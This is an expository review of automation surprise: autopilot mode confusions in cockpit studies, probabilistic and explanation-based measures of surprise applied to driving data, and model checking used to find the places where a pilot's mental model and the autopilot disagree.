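# Surprise and unpredictability in interacting autonomous technical systems

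## What it means for a machine to surprise its human partners

Autopilots, self-driving cars and AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer all act without a human command for each step. They sometimes do things that the people working with them did not expect, often when no part has broken. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, began describing this problem in airline cockpits in the 1980s, and much of the best evidence still comes from there.

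In a typical case, an airliner climbing on autopilot suddenly levels off. The two pilots look at the instruments, then at each other, and one asks, "Did you make it do that?" Neither did. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown the Boeing 737, describes this scene in his 2012 magazine article *When the airplane is more technically advanced than you*. He gives no cause. One pilot may have entered an altitude limit before take-off and forgotten it, or the autopilot may have followed a rule that neither pilot knew. Dekker points out that to foresee the level-off, a pilot needs an accurate idea of how the system works and must remember every earlier instruction to it, including those somebody else entered on the ground. The displays in most automated cockpits of the time gave little help, because pilots had to work out the coming climb or descent from dots, lines and moving green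 banana shapes on a map of the horizontal route.

Surprise is a mismatch between what an observer expected and what happened, so the same event can surprise one person and not another. An engineer who had written the autopilot's altitude rules, sitting behind the two pilots, might have expected the level-off. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way its operator did not expect. Dekker, for example, once flew along at 2,500 feet in a small aircraft with an advanced autopilot, looking for the setting that would start a climb, until the air traffic controller asked whether he was going to climb. Startle, by contrast, is a bodily reaction to a sudden, threatening signal. David Woods, who has studied surprises in aviation and other industries for four decades, told Steven Shorrock in *On Being Prepared to Be Surprised* that people on the flight deck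 sometimes misuse the word.

Expectations come from a mental model, a person's working idea of how a machine behaves and what it will do next. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) describes how a pilot takes in selected information about the aircraft, interprets it through the mental model, and predicts what the aircraft will do. If the prediction fails, either the information or the model was wrong. A pilot who misreads a display and a pilot who misunderstands the autopilot can therefore experience the same surprise for different reasons, and a clearer display will help only the first.

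Unpredictability is different from surprise. A system is unpredictable to the extent that nobody can foresee its behaviour from the available information, whether or not anyone is surprised.

### Faults, correct actions and chance

Pilots often attribute automation surprises to a malfunction. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) asked 200 airline pilots in a questionnaire to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Of the 180 who reported an event, 63% named a system malfunction among its causes. De Boer and Dekker thought this answer more probably reflected a poor understanding of the system, because aviation systems are highly reliable. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no maintenance records to test it against.

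The guess matters because "malfunction" can mean a fault, an unexpected but correct action, or a process nobody could have foreseen, and each can occur with or without surprise.

A fault means that a part has broken or no longer works to its specification. Many faults are predictable. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a home thermostat used as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, a job it was not built for. Anyone who has read its rated temperature range can predict that it will fail there. Other faults confuse the people who encounter them. For *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) interviewed 20 pilots and collected 48 cases of surprise. In one, at the start of a long night flight, the autopilot disengaged a few seconds after every attempt to engage it. The crew checked the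 circuit breakers, consulted technicians on the ground and finally turned back. The pilot later learned that a sensor problem had probably kept the aircraft's systems in the state meant for the ground. The autopilot will not engage in that state, so it was following its rules on a false input.

A machine that is working correctly can still do something unexpected. One of de Boer and Dekker's pilots described entering a new approach into the flight computer when already on the approach, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the start of the procedure. The pilot knew exactly why this happens and was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

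Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave airline pilots written scenarios in which a properly functioning system behaved oddly, asked them to explain why, and received 178 usable questionnaires. In one scenario, a controller assigns a different runway and the pilot enters the change correctly, but the aircraft continues on its old heading without joining the new approach. Approach routes are usually defined from the runway outwards, so changing the runway can leave a gap in the stored flight plan, and when the computer reaches a gap it may hold the last good heading. If the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, no gap appears and the aircraft turns as expected. The behaviour looks arbitrary to the pilot, although the same inputs in the same position always produce the same result. Of the 89 pilots who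 received this scenario, 58% could not offer an acceptable explanation, compared with 9% for the simplest scenario, in which the aircraft overshoots a radio beam after a sharp turn, as it would under a human pilot. Years of flying and hours in the air made no difference to the scores. The questionnaire tested whether pilots could explain the behaviour, not whether it would surprise them, so the evidence is indirect, but a pilot who cannot explain an event at a desk is unlikely to foresee it in flight.

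A process can be unpredictable without surprising anyone. Lottery machines are designed so that nobody can foresee the next ball, but no ball surprises people because they expect not to know which one will come. One common formula for surprise would still give every ball a high score. Predictability also depends on who has which information. In the runway case, an engineer with access to the stored flight plan could forecast the missed turn, but the pilot could not, because the gap was hard to see. In groups of machines, another source of unpredictability is emergent behaviour, which nobody designed into any one machine.

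Trippe and Mauro retrieved 558 automation-related reports that US airline crews had filed in 2012 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential national database. They judged that 234 of the reports described a surprise, and could identify a trigger in 213. The trigger was the pilots' own actions in 66% of these, and the automation or another technical system in 24%. More than half of the pilot-triggered cases began when the crew was trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control, so "pilot error" does not describe them adequately. The 24% is well below the 63% in the Dutch survey, as one would expect if pilots often call a correct action a malfunction. The comparison is rough, however, because the Dutch pilots could tick several causes, the American reports come only from crews who chose to file one, and when crews blamed a broken component, their reports rarely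 included what the mechanics found.

### Situational and fundamental surprise

Surprises also differ in how much they make a person rethink. The two pilots in Dekker's scene can correct a single fact and continue if they discover an old altitude limit in the flight computer. But if the autopilot turns out to level off under a rule they had never heard of, they have to ask what else they have misunderstood.

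The distinction between situational and fundamental surprise goes back to the Israeli researcher Zvi Lanir, who published a book in 1983 on the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked an unprepared Israel. A situational surprise is an unlikely event that still fits a person's picture of the world, while a fundamental surprise shows that the picture is wrong. Writers on the subject often illustrate the difference with an anecdote about the dictionary-maker Noah Webster, who comes home and finds his wife in the arms of a servant. Her surprise is situational because she knew about the affair and only misjudged when he would return, whereas his is fundamental because he has to revise his idea of his marriage.

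Lanir called the 1973 war a fundamental surprise for Israel, and, as Shapira explains in *Early Warning Revisited*, he meant more than a failure to anticipate when and where the attack would come. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, calls the same war a situational surprise for the Israeli intelligence community. These views may not conflict, because Lanir regarded fundamental surprise as a crisis of a whole nation's assumptions, and an intelligence service can misjudge the date of an attack but still understand the situation broadly, even as the public's assumptions collapse. Still, since specialists classify even this well-documented war differently, cockpit incidents are unlikely to fall cleanly into the two categories.

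Woods, Dekker and colleagues brought the idea into safety science and used it to explain why organisations learn so little from some accidents. People tend to reduce a fundamental surprise to a situational one. In one of their examples, staff dismissed a fire at an overseas site as irrelevant until they had a fire of their own. In a later interview with Shorrock, Woods shifted the emphasis from the event to the response. People can adjust their model just enough to account for what happened, or they can rebuild it, so the same event can be treated as either kind of surprise. *Fundamental on Situational Surprise*, by Wears and Webb, describes an information-technology incident that was both at once. People first explained the incident as a component failure, and Wears and Webb think that the early arrival of this explanation helped draw attention away from the deeper lesson.

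### The dispute over the word "autonomous"

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a human command for each one. A human-machine team consists of people and autonomous systems whose tasks depend on one another and serve a shared goal. Both terms are widely used, though "autonomous system" has determined critics.

Defenders of the term "autonomy" want it to mark a real difference between kinds of machine. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) say that automation performs a narrow task its designers specified in advance, whereas autonomy has some authority over its own actions, learns, and can cope with situations nobody designed it for. In their example, a pilot readily trusts his life to the autopilot but would recoil if his commanders replaced his trusted wingman with a drone on a dangerous mission. He can check the autopilot's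 rigid job, but he has to believe that the drone will help when he needs it, and that belief draws on habits people developed for dealing with one another. Lyons and colleagues therefore tie teamwork to communication, shared goals and shared mental models. They also concede that, since machines run on algorithms, the line between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder."

Bradshaw and colleagues think the word "autonomous" does harm. Their first objection is that it conflates self-sufficiency (being able to manage a task unaided) with self-directedness (being free of outside control), although a machine can have one without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than their operators let them, but a large team of engineers directed them in detail because the consequences of a mistake were too serious. The opposite error is to give a machine more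 freedom than its competence warrants. Their second objection is that self-sufficiency always depends on the task and the setting. Even a thermostat looks autonomous if the job is small enough, and no machine or person performs competently in every situation. They conclude that "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer. They cite the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense and had decided that people supervise every machine to some degree.

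The disagreement over the word "autonomous" matters here because a label sets expectations. Someone who hears it may expect competence everywhere, but Bradshaw and colleagues warn that a system can perform very well in the conditions its designers had in mind and fail badly when those conditions change. Part of the disagreement arises because Lyons and colleagues describe what autonomy could or should be able to do, while Bradshaw and colleagues describe the machines of 2013. Current AI systems handle a far wider range of tasks than a rover did, which weakens the comparison with thermostats. The criticism of the word still applies, though, because these systems also have limits, and people may find it harder to tell where those limits are. Most of the criticism does not apply to the plain definition in terms of commands, because that definition does not imply that the machine can manage without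 people.

### From the glass cockpit to AI agents

In 1989 Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, reported to NASA on airliners with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens had replaced many of the dials. Pilots describing incidents to him asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) added questions from their own studies, including "How did I get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input.

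Researchers took longer to settle on a name for the problem, and some preferred "mode confusion" or "lack of mode awareness". By 1996 the term "automation surprises" had spread to medicine, where Richard Cook and Woods used it in the title of a paper on anaesthesia. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), a chapter in the *Handbook of Human Factors and Ergonomics*, became the standard account.

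In their 1998 report, Woods and Sarter argued that the risk of surprise is greatest when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They blamed such incidents on the coordination between people and automation, and found the same pattern among physicians using computer-based devices in critical care. Designers who learned of the incidents, by contrast, tended to answer that the equipment had "performed as designed" and to blame erratic pilots, while others blamed automation itself.

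De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, estimated from the Dutch survey that an airline pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. Nine in ten of these events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage. But Dekker's *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (2019) still presented them to software and systems engineers as a significant safety concern.

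By then it had spread beyond aircraft to hospital equipment, networks of software and self-driving cars. The newest case is the AI agent, a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using other software. Woods and Sarter's three conditions apply to it with little adjustment. Engineers wrote down the rule behind the missed runway turn, so a patient pilot could look it up. The second condition is worse for AI agents because they acquire much of their behaviour through training, and many of their surprises therefore have no written rule behind them.

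## How surprise is measured

Researchers need a numerical measure of surprise to tell whether autopilots or AI agents surprise people more, or whether a redesign has helped. Most such measures start with probability. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) follow Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi in requiring that the observer be uncertain about what will happen and that the score depend on what the observer believes at the time. In practice, researchers express the observer's expectations as probabilities and compare them with the event.

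### Improbability and change of belief

Surprisal, which goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, measures how improbable an event was:

S(x) = −log P(x)

Here x is the event and P(x) is the probability the observer gave it beforehand. If the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit. An event with probability one half scores 1 bit, one with probability one quarter scores 2 bits, and a certain event scores 0. The minus sign makes the score positive, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative.

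Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi developed, measures how far the event changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose the observer is weighing several hypotheses about the machine, and call any one of them M. P(M) is the observer's belief in M before the event, P(x|M) is the probability of the event if M is true, and P(M|x) is the belief in M afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives the updated belief:

P(M|x) = P(x|M) × P(M) / P(x)

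Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the updated beliefs from the prior ones:

D = Σ P(M|x) × log [P(M|x) / P(M)]

Σ means a sum over all the hypotheses. Each logarithm measures how much more or less credible one hypothesis has become, and the formula averages these changes, giving the most weight to the hypotheses the observer now finds most credible. If no belief changes, every ratio is 1 and the total is 0.

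The unexpected level-off can be worked through with invented numbers. An operator is 95% sure that the autopilot is in mode A, which keeps climbing, and gives 5% to mode B, which levels off at a stored altitude. Over the next minute, a level-off has probability 0.01 in mode A and 0.9 in mode B, so the operator's overall probability for a level-off is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0545. When the aircraft does level off, the surprisal is −log₂ 0.0545, or about 4.2 bits. The operator's belief in mode B rises to 0.045 / 0.0545, about 83%, and in mode A falls to about 17%. Bayesian surprise is then 0.83 × log₂(0.83/0.05) + 0.17 × log₂(0.17/0.95), or about 2.9 bits. The same arithmetic applies to real autopilots, which have many more modes.

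For an engineer in the seat behind who had assigned mode B a 90% probability, the same event would have a surprisal of only 0.3 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 0.14 bits.

The two measures differ when an event is improbable but the observer learns nothing from it. If a lottery drum holds 49 balls, whichever ball comes out first has a surprisal of 5.6 bits, more than the level-off. Yet someone who is sure that the draw is fair learns nothing about the drum, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. The 2026 paper *Mutual Information Surprise* makes the same point with darts that land at random on a board. An alarm based on surprisal would go off constantly if it were connected to a sensor that produced random noise. The autopilot example shows some of this effect too. Most of the 1.3-bit difference between the two scores comes from the 17% probability that the operator still gives to mode A, in which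 the level-off was a fluke.

Bayesian surprise can understate rare and important events, because each new observation changes an observer's beliefs less as evidence accumulates. *Mutual Information Surprise* gives the example of the J particle, which had an unusually long lifetime for a particle of its kind. That one observation would hardly have changed physicists' general beliefs about particle lifetimes. Bayes' theorem also only shifts belief among hypotheses that the observer already has. A pilot who discovers that the autopilot levelled off under a rule he had never heard of must add a new hypothesis, which the formula has no term for. Bayesian surprise therefore suits situational surprise much better than fundamental surprise.

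### Surprise in traffic

The probabilities in the autopilot example were given, but nobody can write down by hand what a driver on a real road expects of every nearby car. Dinparastdjadid and her co-authors, who worked at the self-driving car company Waymo, used a prediction model trained on recordings of real traffic. The model takes in the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of other road users, and produces several possible paths for a vehicle, each with a probability. Around each future point on a path, it also gives a spread of likely positions, which is wider for points further in the future. Adding up these spreads for a single moment gives a probability for every place the vehicle might be.

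The researchers calculated surprisal by comparing a vehicle's actual position with a forecast made one second earlier. They calculated Bayesian surprise by comparing two forecasts of the same future moment, a current one and one made two seconds earlier. Comparing forecasts can reveal a sudden manoeuvre sooner, because hard braking has little immediate effect on a car's position but a larger effect on where it will be later.

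Both measures needed repair. Surprisal requires separate outcomes, so the researchers had to divide the road into small bins, and as the bins shrink, the probability of each one falls and the score grows without limit. Surprisal also gives a positive score to the most likely outcome. That conflicts with an experiment by Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004), who showed people sets of probabilities and outcomes and asked how surprised they were. The most expected outcome did not surprise them. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore proposed residual information, which compares the event with the most likely alternative:

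R(x) = log [max P(x′) / P(x)]

Here max P(x′) is the probability of the most likely outcome. If that outcome occurs, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. As the bins shrink, their width cancels out of the ratio, so the score approaches a fixed value. Every ball in the lottery correctly scores 0, because all the balls were equally likely. The level-off still scores about 4.1 bits, because a continued climb was about 17 times as probable.

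*Mutual Information Surprise* objects that finding the most likely outcome would require an all-knowing oracle. That objection is too strong for the traffic case, where the most likely outcome is the peak of the model's own forecast, but it does raise the question of whether the forecast resembles what anyone expects.

The second repair, antithesis, addresses the problem that Bayesian surprise is almost never zero in traffic. A later forecast uses more information, so it is usually sharper than an earlier one even when nothing odd has happened. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also describe a car on a motorway with its indicator on. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch the indicator off. Learning which is true changes an observer's beliefs considerably, but neither answer is surprising. Antithesis uses the same formula as Bayesian surprise but counts only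 outcomes that were less likely than a typical outcome under the earlier forecast and became more likely under the new one. It therefore ignores evidence that merely confirms one of several reasonable guesses.

The researchers demonstrated the measures on two events recorded by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car cut in front of the vehicle on its left. In the other, a car stopped abruptly in the middle of a right turn, and the vehicle behind had to respond. The researchers looked for a peak about 5 seconds into the first recording and 5.5 seconds into the second. Surprisal clearly failed to return to zero, especially in the braking event, and antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise. The size of the antithesis peak depended on the settings. Comparing the present forecast with an older one made the peak higher and earlier, but changing how far ahead the forecasts extended had no consistent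 effect.

The two events show that the method runs on real traffic, but the researchers picked them because the manoeuvres looked surprising. They did not report how often the measures would raise false alarms in ordinary driving, and they did not ask any drivers to rate the events. They also left open how to filter out surprising events that are irrelevant to the driver. For example, a pedestrian who darts across a path in a nearby park may score highly but not matter to a driver on the highway.

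### Later measures

Drivers are seldom truly surprised in recorded traffic, which makes surprise hard to study there. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, therefore estimated how much surprise a scene could produce. The team, led from the chip company NVIDIA, asked how differently other road users would probably move if one vehicle had behaved differently. In symbols:

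S(ξ) = D(F(ξ), F(G(ξ)))

ξ is the scene, G edits one vehicle's movement, F forecasts how the other road users will move, and D measures the distance between the forecasts made with and without the edit. A large distance means their behaviour depends heavily on that vehicle, so an unexpected move by it could force them to brake or swerve.

Ding and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by having five people each choose the more interactive scene in 1,000 pairs. They trained a second model on these choices and used it to rank all the scenes in their test set. Their best version of surprise potential replaced a vehicle's recent past with other short manoeuvres, such as a turn or a lane change. Its ranking correlated with the second model's at more than 0.82, whereas simple rules based on speed or distance stayed below 0.3. This is good evidence that the score finds scenes in which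 road users affect one another. However, the five people were not asked to judge surprise, and the 0.82 measures agreement with a model of their choices.

Waymo's more recent work connects surprise to what drivers do. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that keeps forecasting the outcome of its current plan. Whenever the forecast is bad, for instance because a crash is becoming likely, the program adds to a running total of surprise, measured with a version of residual information. When the total reaches a threshold, the simulated driver makes a new plan.

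In one run, the car ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to re-plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake pedal, so its own car began to slow after 1.4 seconds. When the researchers removed the accumulation step, the simulated driver reacted much faster than people do.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model on two kinds of emergency and then tested it, with the same settings, on a third, in which a car turns right at a red light without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator, with 26 people in each of two versions of the test. But when an oncoming car drifted only partly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its reaction times also varied less than theirs,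 probably because it used one fixed set of settings to represent many different drivers.

In June 2026 Waymo announced that it uses this model, which it calls ReD (for Reference Driver), as a benchmark for how well its cars avoid crashes. The announcement quotes one of the researchers, Arkady Zgonnikov of Delft University of Technology, saying the model can "simulate the internal 'surprise' a driver feels during a conflict". The published tests do not support so strong a claim, because they compared braking, steering and collisions, and nobody asked the drivers how surprised they were. The running total is also not a pure measure of surprise, since it combines what the driver did not expect with what the driver does not want. It may predict reactions well because it combines them.

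*Mutual Information Surprise* moves furthest from the everyday meaning of the word. Its concern is a machine that learns from its own observations, such as a robotic laboratory, and its measure tracks whether the machine is still learning. Mutual information, I(x; y), is the amount by which knowing an input x reduces uncertainty about an output y. The new measure is the change in the estimated mutual information after a batch of new observations:

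MIS = Î(n+m) − Î(n)

The hat on the I marks an estimate, n is the number of earlier observations, and m is the number of new ones. A surprise occurs when the change falls outside the range normally expected by chance. A change above this range can mean that the machine has found something new or that noise has decreased. A change below it can mean that the data have become noisier or that the machine keeps sampling the same spot.

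In six simulations built on a simple rule (the remainder after dividing by ten), the measure stayed inside its range during ordinary exploration and left it in the predicted direction in the other five. In a simulated task of mapping air pollution, a policy based on the measure reduced the average error by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method it supervised. The measure therefore looks useful for controlling a learning machine, but it is an odd account of surprise. In one simulation, the same correct observation repeated 100 times counted as a surprise, although a person would more likely have been bored. The measure also needs at least two new observations, so a single level-off could never trigger it.

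### Surprise as difficulty of explaining

The traffic measures all start from a forecast, whereas a rival view in psychology starts with how people make sense of an event after it happens. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane argue that people judge how surprising an event is by how much mental work it takes to explain. A man who finds his wallet missing from his pocket can think at once of theft or carelessness. If his belt is missing from his trousers, he can think of hardly any explanation, and he is more surprised.

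Foster and Keane tested this idea in eight experiments with 316 students at University College Dublin. The students read short stories with an unexpected ending, and in six of the experiments they rated their surprise from 1 to 7. In one story, Rebecca goes for a swim at the beach and then notices that her skin has turned red or turquoise, depending on the version. The table gives the main comparisons.

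| Experiment | Students | Comparison | Mean surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Stories with easily explained endings / with puzzling endings | 3.74 / 5.19 |
| 2 | 40 | Story contains part of an explanation / does not | 2.90 / 4.41 |
| 3 | 40 | Student explains the ending first / answers comprehension questions first | 4.40 / 5.27 |
| 4 | 60 | Same comparison as in experiment 3 | 5.09 / 5.56 |
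| 5 | 40 | Student gives one explanation / three explanations (easily explained endings only) | 3.17 / 3.75 |
| 6b | 32 | Story comes with a helpful keyword / a misleading one | 4.52 / 5.37 |

The gap between easily explained and puzzling endings was large in every experiment that measured it, but it does not settle the dispute with probability theories. Foster and Keane sorted the endings by asking other people whether each one fell "within the range of reasonable outcomes", which is close to asking whether it was likely. The second experiment has a similar problem, because learning that a woman's handbag was open makes the loss of her wallet both easier to explain and more probable.

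Experiment 5 is harder to explain with a probability theory. Everyone got the same stories and endings, but students who had to produce three explanations were more surprised by the easily explained endings than students who had to produce one. For the puzzling endings the number made no difference (5.72 and 5.76), perhaps because the ratings were already near the top of the scale. The result makes sense if people judge surprise by the effort of explaining, whereas it is hard to see why a third explanation of a sunburn should make the sunburn less probable.

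The last three experiments used the same stories with different groups of 32 students. In one story, a man on holiday in a French village looks up from his café table and sees a rhino charging through the room. The keyword "circus" helps explain the rhino, but "copycat" does not. Helpful keywords led students to give more explanations (an average of 1.73, against 1.48) and lowered their surprise. When a separate group estimated the probability of each ending, the keywords had no reliable overall effect on the estimates.

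Foster and Keane's conclusion that probability is a poor predictor of surprise goes further than their data allow. The probability estimates varied a good deal between sets of stories, and a study of only 32 students could easily miss a modest effect. Students also gave the easily explained endings an average probability of 37% and the puzzling ones 10%, so probability did follow the largest difference in surprise. The experiments are more convincing evidence that ease of explanation accounts for some surprise that probability does not.

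Probability measures also face a more basic difficulty. *Predicting Surprise Judgments from Explanation Graphs*, by Foster and Keane, describes it as the missing-expectations problem. Someone watching television at home has no belief about whether a rock will come through the window, but is surprised when one does. Bayesian surprise requires a prior belief, so a researcher has to reconstruct one afterwards. Foster and Keane's alternative is a computer model that links the words in people's explanations into a network and calculates surprise from the network's structure. Its scores correlated at 0.77 with average human ratings across 18 versions of the stories. The model cannot produce explanations itself. Someone first has to collect them from people who have already read about the event, so the model could not run in a cockpit or a car.

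The explanation view fits the pilot who understood why the aircraft might turn back and was surprised only for an instant. It also predicts that the missed runway turn, which most pilots could not explain, would surprise them strongly and for longer. However, nobody in that study rated their surprise.

### Whose expectations the score uses

Every computed score depends on the beliefs used to calculate it. The level-off scores 4.2 bits with the operator's beliefs and 0.3 bits with the engineer's. An investigator who has only the aircraft's data cannot tell which score applies to the person at the controls.

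Waymo's learned model uses the general pattern of traffic in place of any one person's beliefs. This is a reasonable stand-in for an attentive, experienced driver, whose expectations also come from watching traffic. But the sensors are not subject to a driver's lapses of attention, and the model does not include a novice's misconceptions. An event that shocked a distracted driver may therefore get a low score, while one that a driver saw coming, perhaps because the other driver had waved, may get a high score. The score is closer to a measure of how unpredictable an event would be to a well-informed observer of traffic than of how much it surprised a particular person. It is adequate for comparing how predictably self-driving cars and human drivers behave, but not for finding the moment when a particular operator lost track of a machine.

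Existing comparisons with people do not close this gap. Macedo and his co-authors gave participants the probabilities, so their experiment tested the formula but not what people would believe on their own. Schumann and colleagues matched the typical reactions of groups rather than individuals. Foster and Keane asked individuals about their surprise at events in stories, but people may be poor judges of how surprised they would be in real life.

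A direct test would record what an operator expects just before an event, calculate the score from those expectations, and compare it with the surprise the operator reports just afterwards. This would be awkward to carry out, because asking pilots about the chance of a level-off will make them start watching for one, and they may have had no expectation before they were asked. Engineers who want a machine to predict its operator's surprise, so that it can explain its actions in advance, have to estimate the operator's expectations without asking.

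## How a single automated system surprises its operators

An analyst can estimate an operator's expectations without asking by writing down a plausible set of them as rules, then compare these with the machine's rules. The machine may surprise the operator wherever the two sets of rules lead to different results. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, and Asaf Degani, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, used this idea to study machines that change mode without a direct command. The comparison helps much less when a machine correctly applies its rules to false information, as happened in two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

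### Mode changes without a command

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a surprise of this kind that Degani had in his own car. He set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control without switching it off, and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten the setting. He lifted his foot to coast along the ramp, and when the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again. The jolt made him lose control as the car sped into an intersection, which was empty.

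The switches looked the same whether or not the cruise control had a speed stored, so a driver who had forgotten pressing the button could not have predicted the jolt, even with a perfect understanding of the device. Andre and Degani assume that a driver should never have to rely on memory for this. That standard is strict, but it seems reasonable here because the driver would have had to remember pressing the button for ten miles.

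The best-studied aviation case comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes and analyses the case. Pilots of these aircraft can climb in vertical-speed mode, where the autopilot holds a set rate of climb, or in airspeed mode, where it varies the rate of climb to keep the airspeed constant. The pilot also sets the altitude at which the climb should end, which "arms" a limit. With no limit armed, the aircraft climbs indefinitely.

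An airliner has to level off gradually, so when it nears the chosen altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to altitude capture mode, which flies a smooth curve into level flight. The autopilot then disarms the altitude limit, because capture mode now serves the same purpose.

In the simulator, one crew had broken off a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude limit, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot went into capture mode, and a small display window that had shown the letters ALT went blank. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This switched the autopilot from capture mode back to vertical-speed mode, but the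 limit was no longer armed. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet still climbing fast. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

The limit had in fact armed. A capture then replaced it, and his own adjustment cancelled the capture. With his explanation, he could correct one fact without changing his mental model, so he could easily have made the same mistake on the next flight.

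The drawing below simplifies the pilot's model and the autopilot to two small state machines. A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in, with an arrow for each event that moves it from one to another. "Adjust climb" means selecting one of the two climbing modes or changing its setting.

```
PILOT'S MODEL

no limit --arm--> limit set --arrive--> level flight
                   |     ^
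                   +-----+
                 adjust climb

AUTOPILOT

no limit --arm--> limit armed --near--> capture --arrive--> level flight
   ^                                       |
   +------------- adjust climb ------------+
                 (they part here)
```

The pilot's model has no capture state, but this alone does no harm, because a good mental model leaves out details the operator does not need. The pilot may know about capture mode and regard it as the way the autopilot carries out the limit. Rushby and colleagues therefore merged the autopilot's "limit armed" and "capture" states, since the aircraft will level off in both. Even after the merger, the pilot's model differs from the autopilot in what happens when the pilot adjusts the climb. In the pilot's model, the adjustment changes how the aircraft gets to 5,000 feet. This is also true of the autopilot before capture begins,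 but after that the adjustment removes the limit altogether.

### Searching for surprises automatically

A person can find the difference by eye in a drawing this small. For larger systems Rushby turned to model checking, a technique from hardware design in which a program works through every state that a system can reach. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, wrote the autopilot and the pilot's model as two sets of rules and ran them together. The condition for their agreement was:

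pilot expects a limit = (limit armed OR capture mode on)

The checking program, Murφ from Stanford University, tried the possible events in different orders and looked for any sequence that made one side true and the other false. On a 1990s desktop computer, it found one in 0.24 seconds. The sequence was to arm the limit, come near the altitude and then select vertical speed, as the captain had done. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real pilots than a list of rules does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

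The search was more useful for checking repairs than for finding the flaw, which Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found by hand, using a list of design features that tend to confuse operators. They proposed keeping the limit armed until the aircraft enters altitude hold. Rushby's search with Murφ showed that this repair created a new surprise, because a pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button during the climb would now cancel the limit without expecting to. Rushby removed that part of the repair and ran the search again. The second problem came from the button that arms the limit, which also disarms it on a second press. If the pilot pressed it again after capture had begun, expecting to cancel the limit, the aircraft would level off anyway. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals of the autopilot, but they had not reported the problem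 with the altitude-hold button.

Rushby's last change made the arming button inactive during capture, and Murφ then found no disagreement in any of the seven states the system could reach. This result makes the design look slightly better than it is, because his rule also switches the button off in the pilot's model and so assumes the pilot knows that the button does nothing during capture. A pilot who did not know this would press the button, expect the limit to go away, and be surprised.

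Better knowledge cannot always prevent a surprise. Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, examined another autopilot after reading a crew's report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The crew were climbing to 27,000 feet and had just passed 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the autopilot was already in capture mode, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At that rate, the 2,000-foot climb from 26,500 feet would have taken more than six minutes.

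Rushby (2001) worked through an example of this autopilot's behaviour in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*. The aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet, enters capture mode at 25,000, and is passing 26,000 when the pilot turns the dial.

| New altitude on the dial | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs and levels off at 27,500 |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs and levels off at 26,500 |
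| 25,500 feet | Descends and levels off at 25,500 |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

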